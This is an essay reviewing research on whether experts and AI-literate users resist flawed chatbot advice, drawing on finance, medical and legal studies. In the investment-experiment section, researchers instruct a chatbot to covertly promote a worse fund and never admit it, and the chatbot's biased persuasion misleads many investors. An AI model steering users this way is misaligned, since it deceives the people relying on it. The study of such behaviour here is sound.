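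A creator's name can supply credibility. In Pan's experiments, viewers found an AI influencer more credible when they believed it was a clone of a real person. A chatbot that borrows a writer's identity might therefore have both her credibility and a machine's apparent lack of self-interest. The two together would discourage scrutiny more than either alone, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

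### An illustration of when checking seems worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how trust can cancel the advantage of being an expert. The figures are invented, and real people don't work this out explicitly. Suppose a user checks an answer only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking:

perceived chance of an error × loss if the error goes uncaught × chance that a check finds it > cost of checking

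Suppose a wrong answer would cost £400. An expert who checks has an 80% chance of finding the error and spends £5 worth of time. A novice has a 30% chance and spends £10 worth. Each bothers to check only when the error rate they perceive is higher than the cost of checking divided by the product of the £400 loss and their chance of finding the error.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks if the perceived chance of an error is above | 1.6% | 8.3% |
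| Expected saving from a check at a perceived 5% | £16.00 | £6.00 |
| Expected saving from a check at a perceived 1% | £3.20 | £1.20 |

When both think a chatbot's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expert checks it and the novice doesn't. If trust in the creator lowers that estimate to 1%, neither checks, so the expert's skill makes no difference to the outcome.

Misplaced trust does the most damage to the users whose checks were most useful. Suppose the chatbot is still wrong 5% of the time. Over 100 answers, the expert would meet five errors on average, which would cost him £2,000. Checking every answer would have cost £500 and caught four of the errors, saving £1,600. His trust therefore leaves him £1,100 worse off. The novice loses nothing by being too trusting, because at a 5% error rate her checks weren't worth their cost.

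An expert can also become complacent because he believes he would notice any mistake just by reading the reply, so he sees little point in looking anything up. If he thinks that a proper check adds only 10 percentage points to his chance of finding an error, he won't do one unless he puts the error rate above 12.5%. A novice, who expects a check to help more, would do one at a lower suspected error rate.

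The calculation also suggests that experts won't check when the possible loss is small. If the recommended magnesium costs £6 more than an equally good bottle, a check saves the expert at most £4.80 and costs him £5, so it isn't worthwhile even if he is certain that the recommendation is bad. If every customer reasonably skips the check, the company can collect the extra £6 from each of them.

Some people will check even a source they trust. Those who enjoy thinking may not find checking a burden, which would fit Priester and Petty's finding that trust didn't reduce these people's scrutiny.

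### When relying on the creator is reasonable

The same arithmetic supports an objection to most of this section. If the chatbot really is wrong only 1% of the time, the expert is right not to check, since he would be spending £5 to save £3.20. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann quote an earlier argument that scrutinising every message may be irrational, because nobody has the time. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, note that deferring to someone else's judgment lets us use expertise we don't have, and that it stops being rational when we have good reason to doubt the claim or the adviser.

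I would put the question for a creator's chatbot this way: does her reliability predict the chatbot's?

A creator's care carries over to her chatbot when the same work produces both her writing and the chatbot's replies. This happens if the chatbot only retrieves passages she has published and shows them word for word, although it may still pick the wrong passage. If she reads every reply before it goes out, the user is relying on her much as he did before.

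The link weakens once a language model composes the answer, because the model can copy the style readers recognise without copying her judgment about which studies to believe. It weakens further on subjects she has never covered. She may have written a lot about magnesium and nothing about doxycycline, but the chatbot answers questions about both in the same confident voice. The link can also break later, when a provider replaces the model or signs a sponsor but keeps the same name at the top.

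The pharmacist can't see any of this in the reply. He could learn more by checking a sample of answers in his own field, which he can do with little effort, but he would need a fair number. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, he has about a 36% chance of finding no errors in twenty answers.

### Evidence that trust matters less than this

A harder objection is that people may follow a chatbot's advice whether or not they trust it, as Landes and colleagues' own experiments suggest. Their participants faced everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people read advice written by a language model. Half believed it came from ChatGPT and half from a human philosopher. They rated the human as more reliable, but the advice influenced their judgments about equally under either label.

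In the second study, 490 people put questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33.4, compared with 38.0 for the useful version.

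Everyone then received sensible-looking advice on a dilemma they had already answered. The advice moved them just as much when it came from the chatbot that had recommended the dancing. The margin of error allows for a loss of influence of up to about 5 points, compared with the roughly 24-point gap between people given selfish and unselfish advice. After that one reply, the average rating of the bad chatbot's quality had recovered to 0.6, regaining most of what it had lost.

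A third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons in the advice persuaded people. Everyone received a recommendation to take the selfish option. Good reasons were no more persuasive than a recommendation followed by a bland restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops become sentient, moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people ask whether the advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

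This result weakens the case that people stop checking because they trust a creator. If users follow any plausible answer, taking the creator's name off the chatbot won't make them careful. But people also ignored good evidence that the adviser was bad, which is hardly reassuring about their vigilance. The result may not carry over to the pharmacist, because moral dilemmas like these have no answer that participants could look up, nothing was at stake, and nobody had followed AdviceAI for years beforehand.

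Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested the role of trust differently. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either neutral or warm (using praise and emojis), and it either did or didn't explain its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

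In each group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed that share, and neither affected decisions through trust. The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most.

Trust may still affect reliance. Warmth and tailoring didn't change how much people trusted the assistant, so the experiment couldn't test the effects of a change in trust. People who rated the assistant as more competent were somewhat more likely to take its side, but they gave those ratings after deciding and may have been justifying their choice. The assistant also had the last word, and no group reconsidered the budget without talking to it, so some people may have switched because they heard the other side of the argument.

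People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI thought the assistant less competent but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge that advice. Self-ratings partly measure confidence, so this result is weak evidence about people who would score well on a test of AI literacy.

The participants in these last experiments had no specialist knowledge. If people reject only what looks obviously wrong, expertise could still help, because more things look obviously wrong to an expert. Almost anyone will reject the idea of a sentient laptop. Taking magnesium and doxycycline together at bedtime sounds fine to most people, but a pharmacist who is reading closely should find it obviously wrong.

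## Do subject knowledge and AI literacy protect users from bad chatbot advice?

Investing is a convenient subject for testing whether knowledge helps people reject a chatbot's bad advice, because researchers can set up a choice with one right answer and measure people's financial knowledge. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this with 2,300 investors recruited online.

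### Two funds, one of them always worse

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods (400 units were worth £1). Investors decided once, for all six periods, how much of each 100 units to put into an index fund, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They saw what the two fund companies charged only after making this decision. Both funds tracked the same invented index, which had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and otherwise fell by 10%.

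Fund A took a commission of 2 units from every payment and a fee of 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. The index multiplied what was left after the commission by the same amount in both funds, so market performance couldn't change which fund was better. To compare them, an investor only had to subtract the commission from the payment and multiply the result by the share left after the percentage fee.

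| Amount paid in each period | Fund A leaves | Fund B leaves | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

The two funds break even at a payment of about 66.7 units, where the 4 units A saves on commission offset its higher percentage fee. A is the better choice for anyone paying in 66 or less, and B for anyone paying in 67 or more, however they feel about risk.

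Before choosing, most investors had to send at least one message to an adviser. For some, the adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to subtly promote one fund, picked at random, and never admit to doing so. When they instead simply asked the model which fund was better, it chose correctly 99% of the time.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the same figure for investors who had an adviser.

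| Who gave the advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no named provider | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's "bank" | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot helped investors a lot when it promoted the better fund and hurt them slightly more than that when it promoted the worse one. Investors hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated their satisfaction with the unnamed chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it was good and 3.75 when it was bad.

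### Naming the bank and disclosing its interest

The "bank" was another participant, whose only role was to collect £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. Greubel and colleagues expected this information to make people more sceptical, but it made no significant difference. A protective effect of perhaps 10 points is within the margin of error, but that would undo only about a third of the harm.

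This result is weaker evidence about trust in a creator than it first appears. The researchers introduced the bank's name and its financial interest together, so if the name made people less careful and the disclosure made them more careful, the two effects could have cancelled out. None of the participants were long-time customers of the bank, either. The comparison does suggest that a vague disclosure ("the bank may gain from your choice") is of little help, since it doesn't identify which recommendation to doubt. Experiments with people shopping for books test more specific labels.

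The human advisers, ordinary people on commission, also had a disclosed interest, but they influenced investors much less than the bank's chatbot did. This could be because people are slower to suspect a machine of having a motive. The chatbot's arguments may also have been better. When GPT-5 mini graded the transcripts for persuasiveness without being told who had written them, the chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and the humans 4.73. That difference in scores accounted for most of the difference in influence, although a gap in influence of about 6 points remained in an analysis that also adjusted for writing style. GPT-5 mini was grading advice it had written itself, which may have biased its scores, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, gave similar results.

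Professional advisers' results were closer to the chatbots'. When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of their investors still chose well, compared with 34.8% for the chatbots combined. Only 200 investors spoke to a professional and the difference could easily be chance, so the experiment can't confidently rank the two. It does suggest that much of the problem is a persuasive adviser with the wrong incentive, whether human or machine.

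### Did the investors who chose well know what they were doing?

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on expertise is that only about 48% of investors who paid in 67 units or more chose the better fund when a chatbot promoted the worse one, compared with 87.7% without advice.

| Share choosing the better fund | Paid in 67 or more (B is better) | Paid in 66 or less (A is better) |
|---|---|---|
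| No advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| Unnamed chatbot promoted the better fund | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Bank chatbot promoted the better fund | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| Unnamed chatbot promoted the worse fund | 48.4% | 15.8% |
| Bank chatbot promoted the worse fund | 47.9% | 18.9% |

Greubel and colleagues conclude that even people who choose well on their own are susceptible to biased advice, and this accurately describes what happened. They also question whether financial literacy is enough to protect investors, but that concern depends on whether the larger investors chose well because they understood the fees, which is doubtful.

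Fund B has the lower percentage fee, and people who have bought real index funds may have learned to look for that. Choosing the lower percentage fee is right for anyone who pays in 67 or more and wrong for everyone else. Without advice, most people in both groups chose B, including 71.9% of the smaller investors, for whom it was the wrong choice.

These figures could arise even if only about 16% of each group worked out the right answer. That rough estimate is the difference between 87.7% and 71.9%, and it assumes that the same share of each group worked out the answer and that everyone else leaned towards B to the same extent. But larger investors scored higher on financial literacy and were more willing to take risks, so the true share could be higher among them. Still, many of the people the chatbot misled had probably given up a rule of thumb after hearing a plausible reason to, whereas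 a pharmacist misled about magnesium would be giving up something he knows.

If the researchers had asked investors for a choice before the chat as well as after it, they could have counted how many had the right answer, could explain it, and dropped it anyway.

The stakes were also tiny. For someone paying in the full 100 units, choosing the worse fund cost about 22 units on average over the six periods, which is less than 6p. An investor who suspected the chatbot was wrong therefore had little reason to check the figures. With a £50,000 pension, the same percentage difference would be about £1,100, and more people might do the calculation. The experiment shows what people do when they aren't trying very hard, which may be how they use chatbots much of the time.

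### What financial literacy added

A more direct way to look for protection is to test investors' knowledge. Everyone answered four standard questions about interest, inflation, percentage changes and the risk of holding shares in a single company. Greubel and colleagues don't report whether the chatbot influenced high scorers less than low scorers, which would be the clearest test, but they do report how financial literacy related to good choices among people who received each kind of advice.

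When the adviser promoted the worse fund, the share of good choices was about 5 percentage points higher for each additional literacy question an investor answered correctly, after adjusting for the amount invested and other characteristics. When it promoted the better fund, literacy made no detectable difference. This pattern is encouraging because more literate investors seem to have resisted some of the bad advice without also rejecting the good. However, they might have chosen better even with no adviser, in which case the chatbot could have swayed them as much as it swayed less literate investors.

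The protection was small either way. Investors averaged 3.49 out of 4 on the financial literacy test, and at least half got every question right. If each correct answer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better fund, an investor with full marks would still have chosen it only about 37% of the time when a chatbot promoted the worse one, compared with 35% for investors overall. Most of the people the chatbot misled were financially literate by this test's standards.

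The test may have been so easy that it did not identify the people who could have resisted the advice. None of its questions covers how to compare a fixed commission with a percentage fee, which was the one thing an investor needed to know. Someone can understand inflation and still not know which fund is cheaper. Similarly, a pharmacist's degree matters less than whether he remembers the specific drug interaction.

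People's self-rated financial experience did not predict whether they resisted the bad advice. Across the whole experiment, investors who worked in finance chose the better fund about 9 points less often than people without a job, other things being equal. That analysis included nearly 40 factors, so one or two odd results are likely by chance. The finding therefore doesn't show that working in finance makes people gullible, but it does make it harder to assume that a finance job protects them.

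### Bigger mistakes are easier to catch

Investors were better at resisting bad advice when the recommended fund was clearly worse. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional unit between an investor's payment and the break-even payment was associated with an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in good choices. Someone paying in 100 units was therefore roughly 20 percentage points more likely to choose well than an otherwise similar person paying in 67, for whom the two funds were almost identical.

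This fits the suggestion by Landes and colleagues that people follow advice unless something looks obviously wrong. If so, subject knowledge could protect someone without making him more suspicious. If the pharmacist remembers the interaction, he may notice the large error in the advice about magnesium even though he didn't set out to check it.

Other evidence also suggests that knowledge helps protect users. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, which encourages them, especially novices, to accept answers without verifying them. Similarly, among Merlin users, the keenest birders were the most likely to reject an identification they couldn't confirm.

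But in both cases the knowledge closely matched the task. The birders knew the birds in their area and were in the habit of looking for themselves. The investors had general financial knowledge and a problem most of them had never seen before. I expect the pharmacist would do better than the investors on magnesium, and about as badly as they did on a question outside pharmacy, such as whether the writer's recommended health insurance is good value. Being a pharmacist wouldn't help him notice that he had left his area of expertise. Trials with working professionals come closer to testing the first half of this guess.

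### People who understand AI are often less keen to use it

AI literacy might protect users in a different way. The software engineer with the same prescription might not ask a language model about it, because she knows how these models fail.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in six of seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The seventh found this for some tasks and the reverse for others. All 36 senior managers surveyed at a European insurance company expected the opposite, choosing to target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

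The first study compared 27 countries, using national figures on AI jobs and training to measure literacy. The other studies used multiple-choice tests instead of self-ratings. One test had 25 questions, which the researchers developed from teaching materials and earlier research. The other had 17, which Claude and ChatGPT wrote to cover a published list of AI skills. People with lower scores were more willing to use AI for university assignments, reported more use over the previous six months, and had a stronger preference for AI over a human on tasks such as recommending what to do on a date.

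In one study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy scores were more receptive to AI even though they rated it as less capable than high scorers did and feared it more. They were also more likely to say that AI seemed magical and filled them with awe, which statistically explained their greater interest. Tully and colleagues compare AI to a conjuring trick, which loses its appeal once someone knows how it works.

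If that explanation is right, the pattern should disappear when AI does something that doesn't seem to need human qualities. The last study tested this with 1,006 people and ten pairs of tasks. In news, for example, one group considered AI writing an opinion piece and the other considered AI checking facts and sources. People with higher scores were less receptive to AI for tasks like writing the opinion piece, but more receptive for tasks like fact-checking. On a seven-point scale, someone with 13 correct answers out of 17 would be about 0.7 points less receptive than someone with 7 for the first kind of task, and about 0.5 points more receptive for the second.

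Checking whether two medicines interact sounds much more like the second kind of task, so the engineer may be more willing than her neighbours to ask a chatbot about magnesium. If so, her AI literacy won't protect her by keeping her away from it. But a chatbot that speaks as a much-loved nutrition writer makes a factual question feel like a conversation with a person. Tully and colleagues didn't test chatbots with personas, so it's hard to say whether she would be more or less willing than her neighbours to ask this one.

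The paper suggests that companies selling to people with low AI literacy may benefit from "promoting an aura of magic around AI", though it warns against exploiting these customers. A creator's chatbot could easily attract the users least able to question it.

### Being willing to use AI is different from accepting its answers

Receptivity is a willingness to use AI, and it does not reliably show how closely someone checks the answers. An engineer may use a chatbot every day and check everything important, while her neighbour uses one twice a year and believes whatever it says.

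The study of university assignments combines willingness to use AI and scrutiny of its output in a single five-point scale. Students scored 4 if they would let AI write the assignment but check the facts before submitting it, and 5 if they would submit it unread. Both groups are equally willing to use AI but differ greatly in how much they scrutinise it. The paper averages the whole scale, so we can't tell whether students with higher AI literacy checked more or just used AI less.

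Avoiding AI protects people from its mistakes but also deprives them of its correct answers, and good chatbot advice helped a great deal in the fund experiment. People may also avoid AI less than they say they will. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Someone who says she would rather ask a pharmacist might still ask a chatbot when the question seems simple and the pharmacy is closed.

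### Do people who understand AI know when it is wrong?

Chatbot users can't check every answer, so they need some sense of which ones to doubt. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied how well people judge their own work when AI helps them. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools, with ChatGPT open beside each question. Participants had to consult it at least once per question.

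| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, from an earlier study | 9.5 |
| People using ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT on its own | 13.7 |
| What people using ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.5 |

People scored higher with ChatGPT's help, but on average they did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers, so whatever checking they did removed at least as many right answers as wrong ones. They also thought they had done far better than they had. In a second study with 452 people, participants earned money for accurate estimates of their scores but were still overconfident.

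Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100. Their ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so confidence was a weak guide to which answers to check. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

People who reported higher AI literacy, whether more technical understanding of AI or more skill at evaluating it critically, were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Those with more technical understanding also overestimated their scores slightly more. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, co-author Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

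AI literacy may make people overconfident, but the evidence is thin. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with a questionnaire in which people described their own abilities, so someone who overrates herself in general would probably report both high literacy and a high score. She would also have filled it in after finishing the questions, when she already believed she had done well. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. A safer conclusion is that people who think they understand AI are a little more overconfident, which matches what Yazan and colleagues found about people who considered themselves familiar with it.

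A proper study would give people one of Tully and colleagues' multiple-choice tests and then count how many wrong chatbot answers they catch. It isn't obvious why high scorers should do well. If the engineer knows that a model is wrong 5% of the time, she can expect some bad answers in every hundred, but she still doesn't know that the one about magnesium is among them. Knowing the error rate might persuade her to look the answer up in a reliable source, which would protect her as well as a pharmacy degree would, but only if she does it.

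### Teaching people how a voice assistant persuades

People need persuasion knowledge to deal with steering. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tried to teach it with two short online courses they wrote about voice assistants such as Alexa, each part of a roughly 25-minute session. One explained why people treat talking machines as if they were human, and what risks follow. The other covered the design features that make assistants persuasive and had students practise recognising and countering them.

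Thirty-six students took the first course and another 34 took the second. They filled in the same questionnaire immediately before and after.

| Average self-rating (1 to 5) | First course: before | First course: after | Second course: before | Second course: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness that assistants try to persuade and sell | 2.75 | 3.21 | 2.98 | 3.73 |
| Trust in assistants with personal information | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.35 | 1.92 |
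| Belief that they can recognise persuasion | 3.31 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| Belief that they can avoid being influenced | 3.42 | 3.00 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Belief that they can resist | 3.31 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 3.29 |

Both courses made students more aware of persuasion and less trusting. Only the second made them feel better at recognising persuasion, and neither made them feel better able to resist it. After the first course, students were significantly less sure that they could avoid being influenced. Markus and colleagues suggest that they had realised how much a voice assistant can influence them without their noticing.

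These numbers can't show that the courses protect anyone. There was no comparison group, and students who have just read that voice assistants are persuasive will naturally agree that they are. The researchers didn't measure behaviour, so a student could have gained half a point of awareness and still bought the first product Alexa suggested. Nearly half of the students used a voice assistant less than once a month or never, so the group was also poorly suited to studying changes in trust.

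Still, the loss of confidence may be the most useful result of the first course. The people answering law-school questions thought they were doing well when they weren't, so they had no reason to check. A student who now doubts she can resist influence might look up the price of a recommended product before buying it. She might also decide that resistance is hopeless and stop trying.

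## Do professionals catch a chatbot's errors in their own field?

Doctors and lawyers have training that matches the task, which most of the misled investors lacked, and a professional duty to check what they sign. So if subject knowledge protects anyone from a chatbot's mistakes, it should protect them. Researchers can test doctors by planting errors in the advice and counting how many follow them, but the evidence on lawyers comes mostly from those whose mistakes were discovered.

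### Doctors given deliberately flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

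| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, as graded by three physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the damage because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors cut correct diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

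Doctors in the trial missed many of the AI's errors despite their medical degrees and 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no group without AI training, and doctors without that training might have followed even more of the errors.

The trial also doesn't measure how many errors reach patients. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, which is probably far more than a doctor would see at work, and the patients were invented. Doctors might check more carefully when a real patient could die, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

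### Sources that make wrong advice harder to resist

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers 46 physicians gave alone and with a language model's help. Overall, the help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each piece of advice supported it, and their judgment greatly affected what they did when they disagreed with the model.

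| | No cited source seemed to support the advice | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

At face value, these figures show that a supporting source adds 43 points to the first row and takes 57 off the second. It therefore helps on balance only if the model is right in at least four disagreements for every three in which the doctor is right. A good model will easily exceed that ratio, but the doctor then adds little protection when the model is wrong.

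The sources may not be the only reason doctors followed the wrong answers. A wrong answer that published work appears to support is probably more plausible than one with no support, so doctors might have followed it even without seeing a source. The 35% also covers only a small part of the data, the cases where the doctor was right at first, the model was wrong and a source seemed to support the model's answer.

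These doctors had considered the sources, so laziness alone doesn't explain their errors. The check misled them because a genuine article can support a claim that is wrong for the patient in question. A pharmacist might likewise confirm that an article cited by the writer's chatbot exists and supports its claim about the benefits of magnesium, and still take the tablets at the wrong time.

### Experience helped radiologists, up to a point

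Radiologists had the same problem with AI systems that read images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories for how likely cancer is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for all ten mammograms in a practice set, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

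| Share of mammograms rated correctly | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience hardly mattered. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists read more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. In this study, experience therefore gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough to make experts safe.

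### How many lawyers file fabricated citations?

Language models sometimes invent court cases or attribute made-up quotations to real ones. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It also includes a few entries where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on 12 October 2026.

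There were 2,184 entries worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States. Lawyers accounted for 587 of the American entries (39%) and people representing themselves for 885. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives almost the same split for June, when the American total was 1,058. The worldwide total has tripled since late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712.

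These numbers show that trained lawyers with a duty to check do file fabricated citations, often enough to annoy judges. But the database can't be used to calculate how often lawyers miss a chatbot's errors, because it leaves out the invented cases they spot and delete before filing. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how many of those drafts contain errors, or how many of the errors lawyers remove.

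For the same reason, the 39% doesn't show that lawyers catch more errors than people without training. Lawyers might file fewer bad citations because they check more or because they use AI less. The growth in cases is also hard to interpret, since it could come from wider use of AI, less checking, or opponents and judges who have learned to look for bad citations.

### What happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*

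Court documents show more clearly how a particular check was missed. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) appointed a retired judge to handle arguments about which documents the insurer had to hand over. The plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

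The trouble began with an outline that a senior lawyer wrote using three AI tools. He was short of time because he was preparing for a different trial, due to start the day the brief was filed. Two of the tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, come from Thomson Reuters, which publishes Westlaw, a standard database for American legal research. The third was Google's Gemini. He emailed the outline to colleagues at a second firm without mentioning AI, and they based the brief on it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

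The retired judge found some of the cited authorities persuasive and went to Westlaw to read them. He couldn't verify two of them and told the lawyers. Later that day they sent a new version of the brief that left out the two bad citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. He threw out the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

A partner at the second firm said in a sworn statement that he "did not doubt the accuracy of any of those citations" and hadn't looked anything up, because he had worked with the senior lawyer for years and respected him. His firm blocked access to CoCounsel for anyone who hadn't completed its training on the tool. That rule didn't help, because the text arrived under a trusted colleague's name and the partner didn't know that AI had helped write it.

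The pharmacist is in much the same position, except that he at least knows he is talking to a chatbot.

### Did the publisher's reputation replace checking?

A publisher's name could make a lawyer careless. Lawyers have relied on Westlaw for decades to reproduce judgments accurately, and hardly anyone would compare its copy of a judgment with the court's own. Skipping that check is sensible with a database, but not with a tool under the same brand that writes new sentences about the judgments.

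Advertising has encouraged the confusion. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes a 2023 claim by Casetext, which created CoCounsel, that its product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* promotes professional tools because they draw on sources that lawyers already trust, although it recommends using the links to check each citation. Elsewhere, Thomson Reuters acknowledges that no generative AI tool will always be accurate.

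Independent tests support that admission. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The publishers' tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. So the publisher's name was some evidence of quality, but far too little to justify filing an answer without reading it. The researchers ran these tests in 2024 and included some deliberately awkward questions, so the rates don't show how often the tools of late 2026 make errors in ordinary work.

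A company's name can be an equally poor guide to a model's accuracy in medicine. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a radiology study that used two OpenAI models. The newer model was 76% accurate when it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and the older one was 27% accurate when it worked from the images themselves.

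It is much harder to establish whether a publisher's reputation stopped lawyers from checking. The senior lawyer in *Lacey* said he believed his notes were accurate, but he didn't attribute that belief to Westlaw's name. He couldn't tell whether the errors came from one of the tools or from his own mistakes in copying the research.

The source of the errors is clearer in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). A lawyer with 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of an appeal brief, then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges found three quotations that weren't in the cited sources, and he admitted that AI had produced all three.

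All the sources were real, but the brief said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case when the court had upheld it. This kind of error is to be expected from a tool that finds real cases but describes them wrongly. It's harder to notice than an invented case, because a lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have found nothing wrong.

The judges warned that lawyers must understand a tool's failings even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers". But they didn't find that trust in Westlaw had caused this failure. The lawyer blamed his unfamiliarity with the program.

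Other cases give more reason for caution. In *Nora v. M & A Transport* (2025), a lawyer blamed Westlaw Precision for three bad citations, then agreed under oath that Westlaw hadn't generated them. She had assumed it was the source because she did all her own research there. The citations had actually come in an email from another lawyer at her firm, so this is a second case of trusting a colleague. Charlotin's database also lists CoCounsel as the tool in an Alabama case, but the judge's opinion, as excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), describes a lawyer who was unprepared at nearly every stage, so faith in a publisher probably wasn't the main cause of his bad citations.

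Many lawyers also fail to check when no legal publisher is involved. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In *Lee v. R&R Home Care* (2025), a lawyer who had used Gemini told the court he knew AI can invent material, yet he hadn't verified his citations. The lawyers in *Lacey* and *Farris* might have filed the same mistakes with any brand of tool.

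Experts have skipped checks because they trusted a colleague. An expert also missed errors made by a respected publisher's tool, but the evidence doesn't show that the publisher's name was the reason.

### When specialists do resist wrong advice

Some specialists do much better than the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations made with AI. The researchers concluded that a pathologist had been misled into adopting the error in only 12 of those 120, or one in ten. The rate is somewhat higher among pathologists who would have been right on their own, because the 120 include cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

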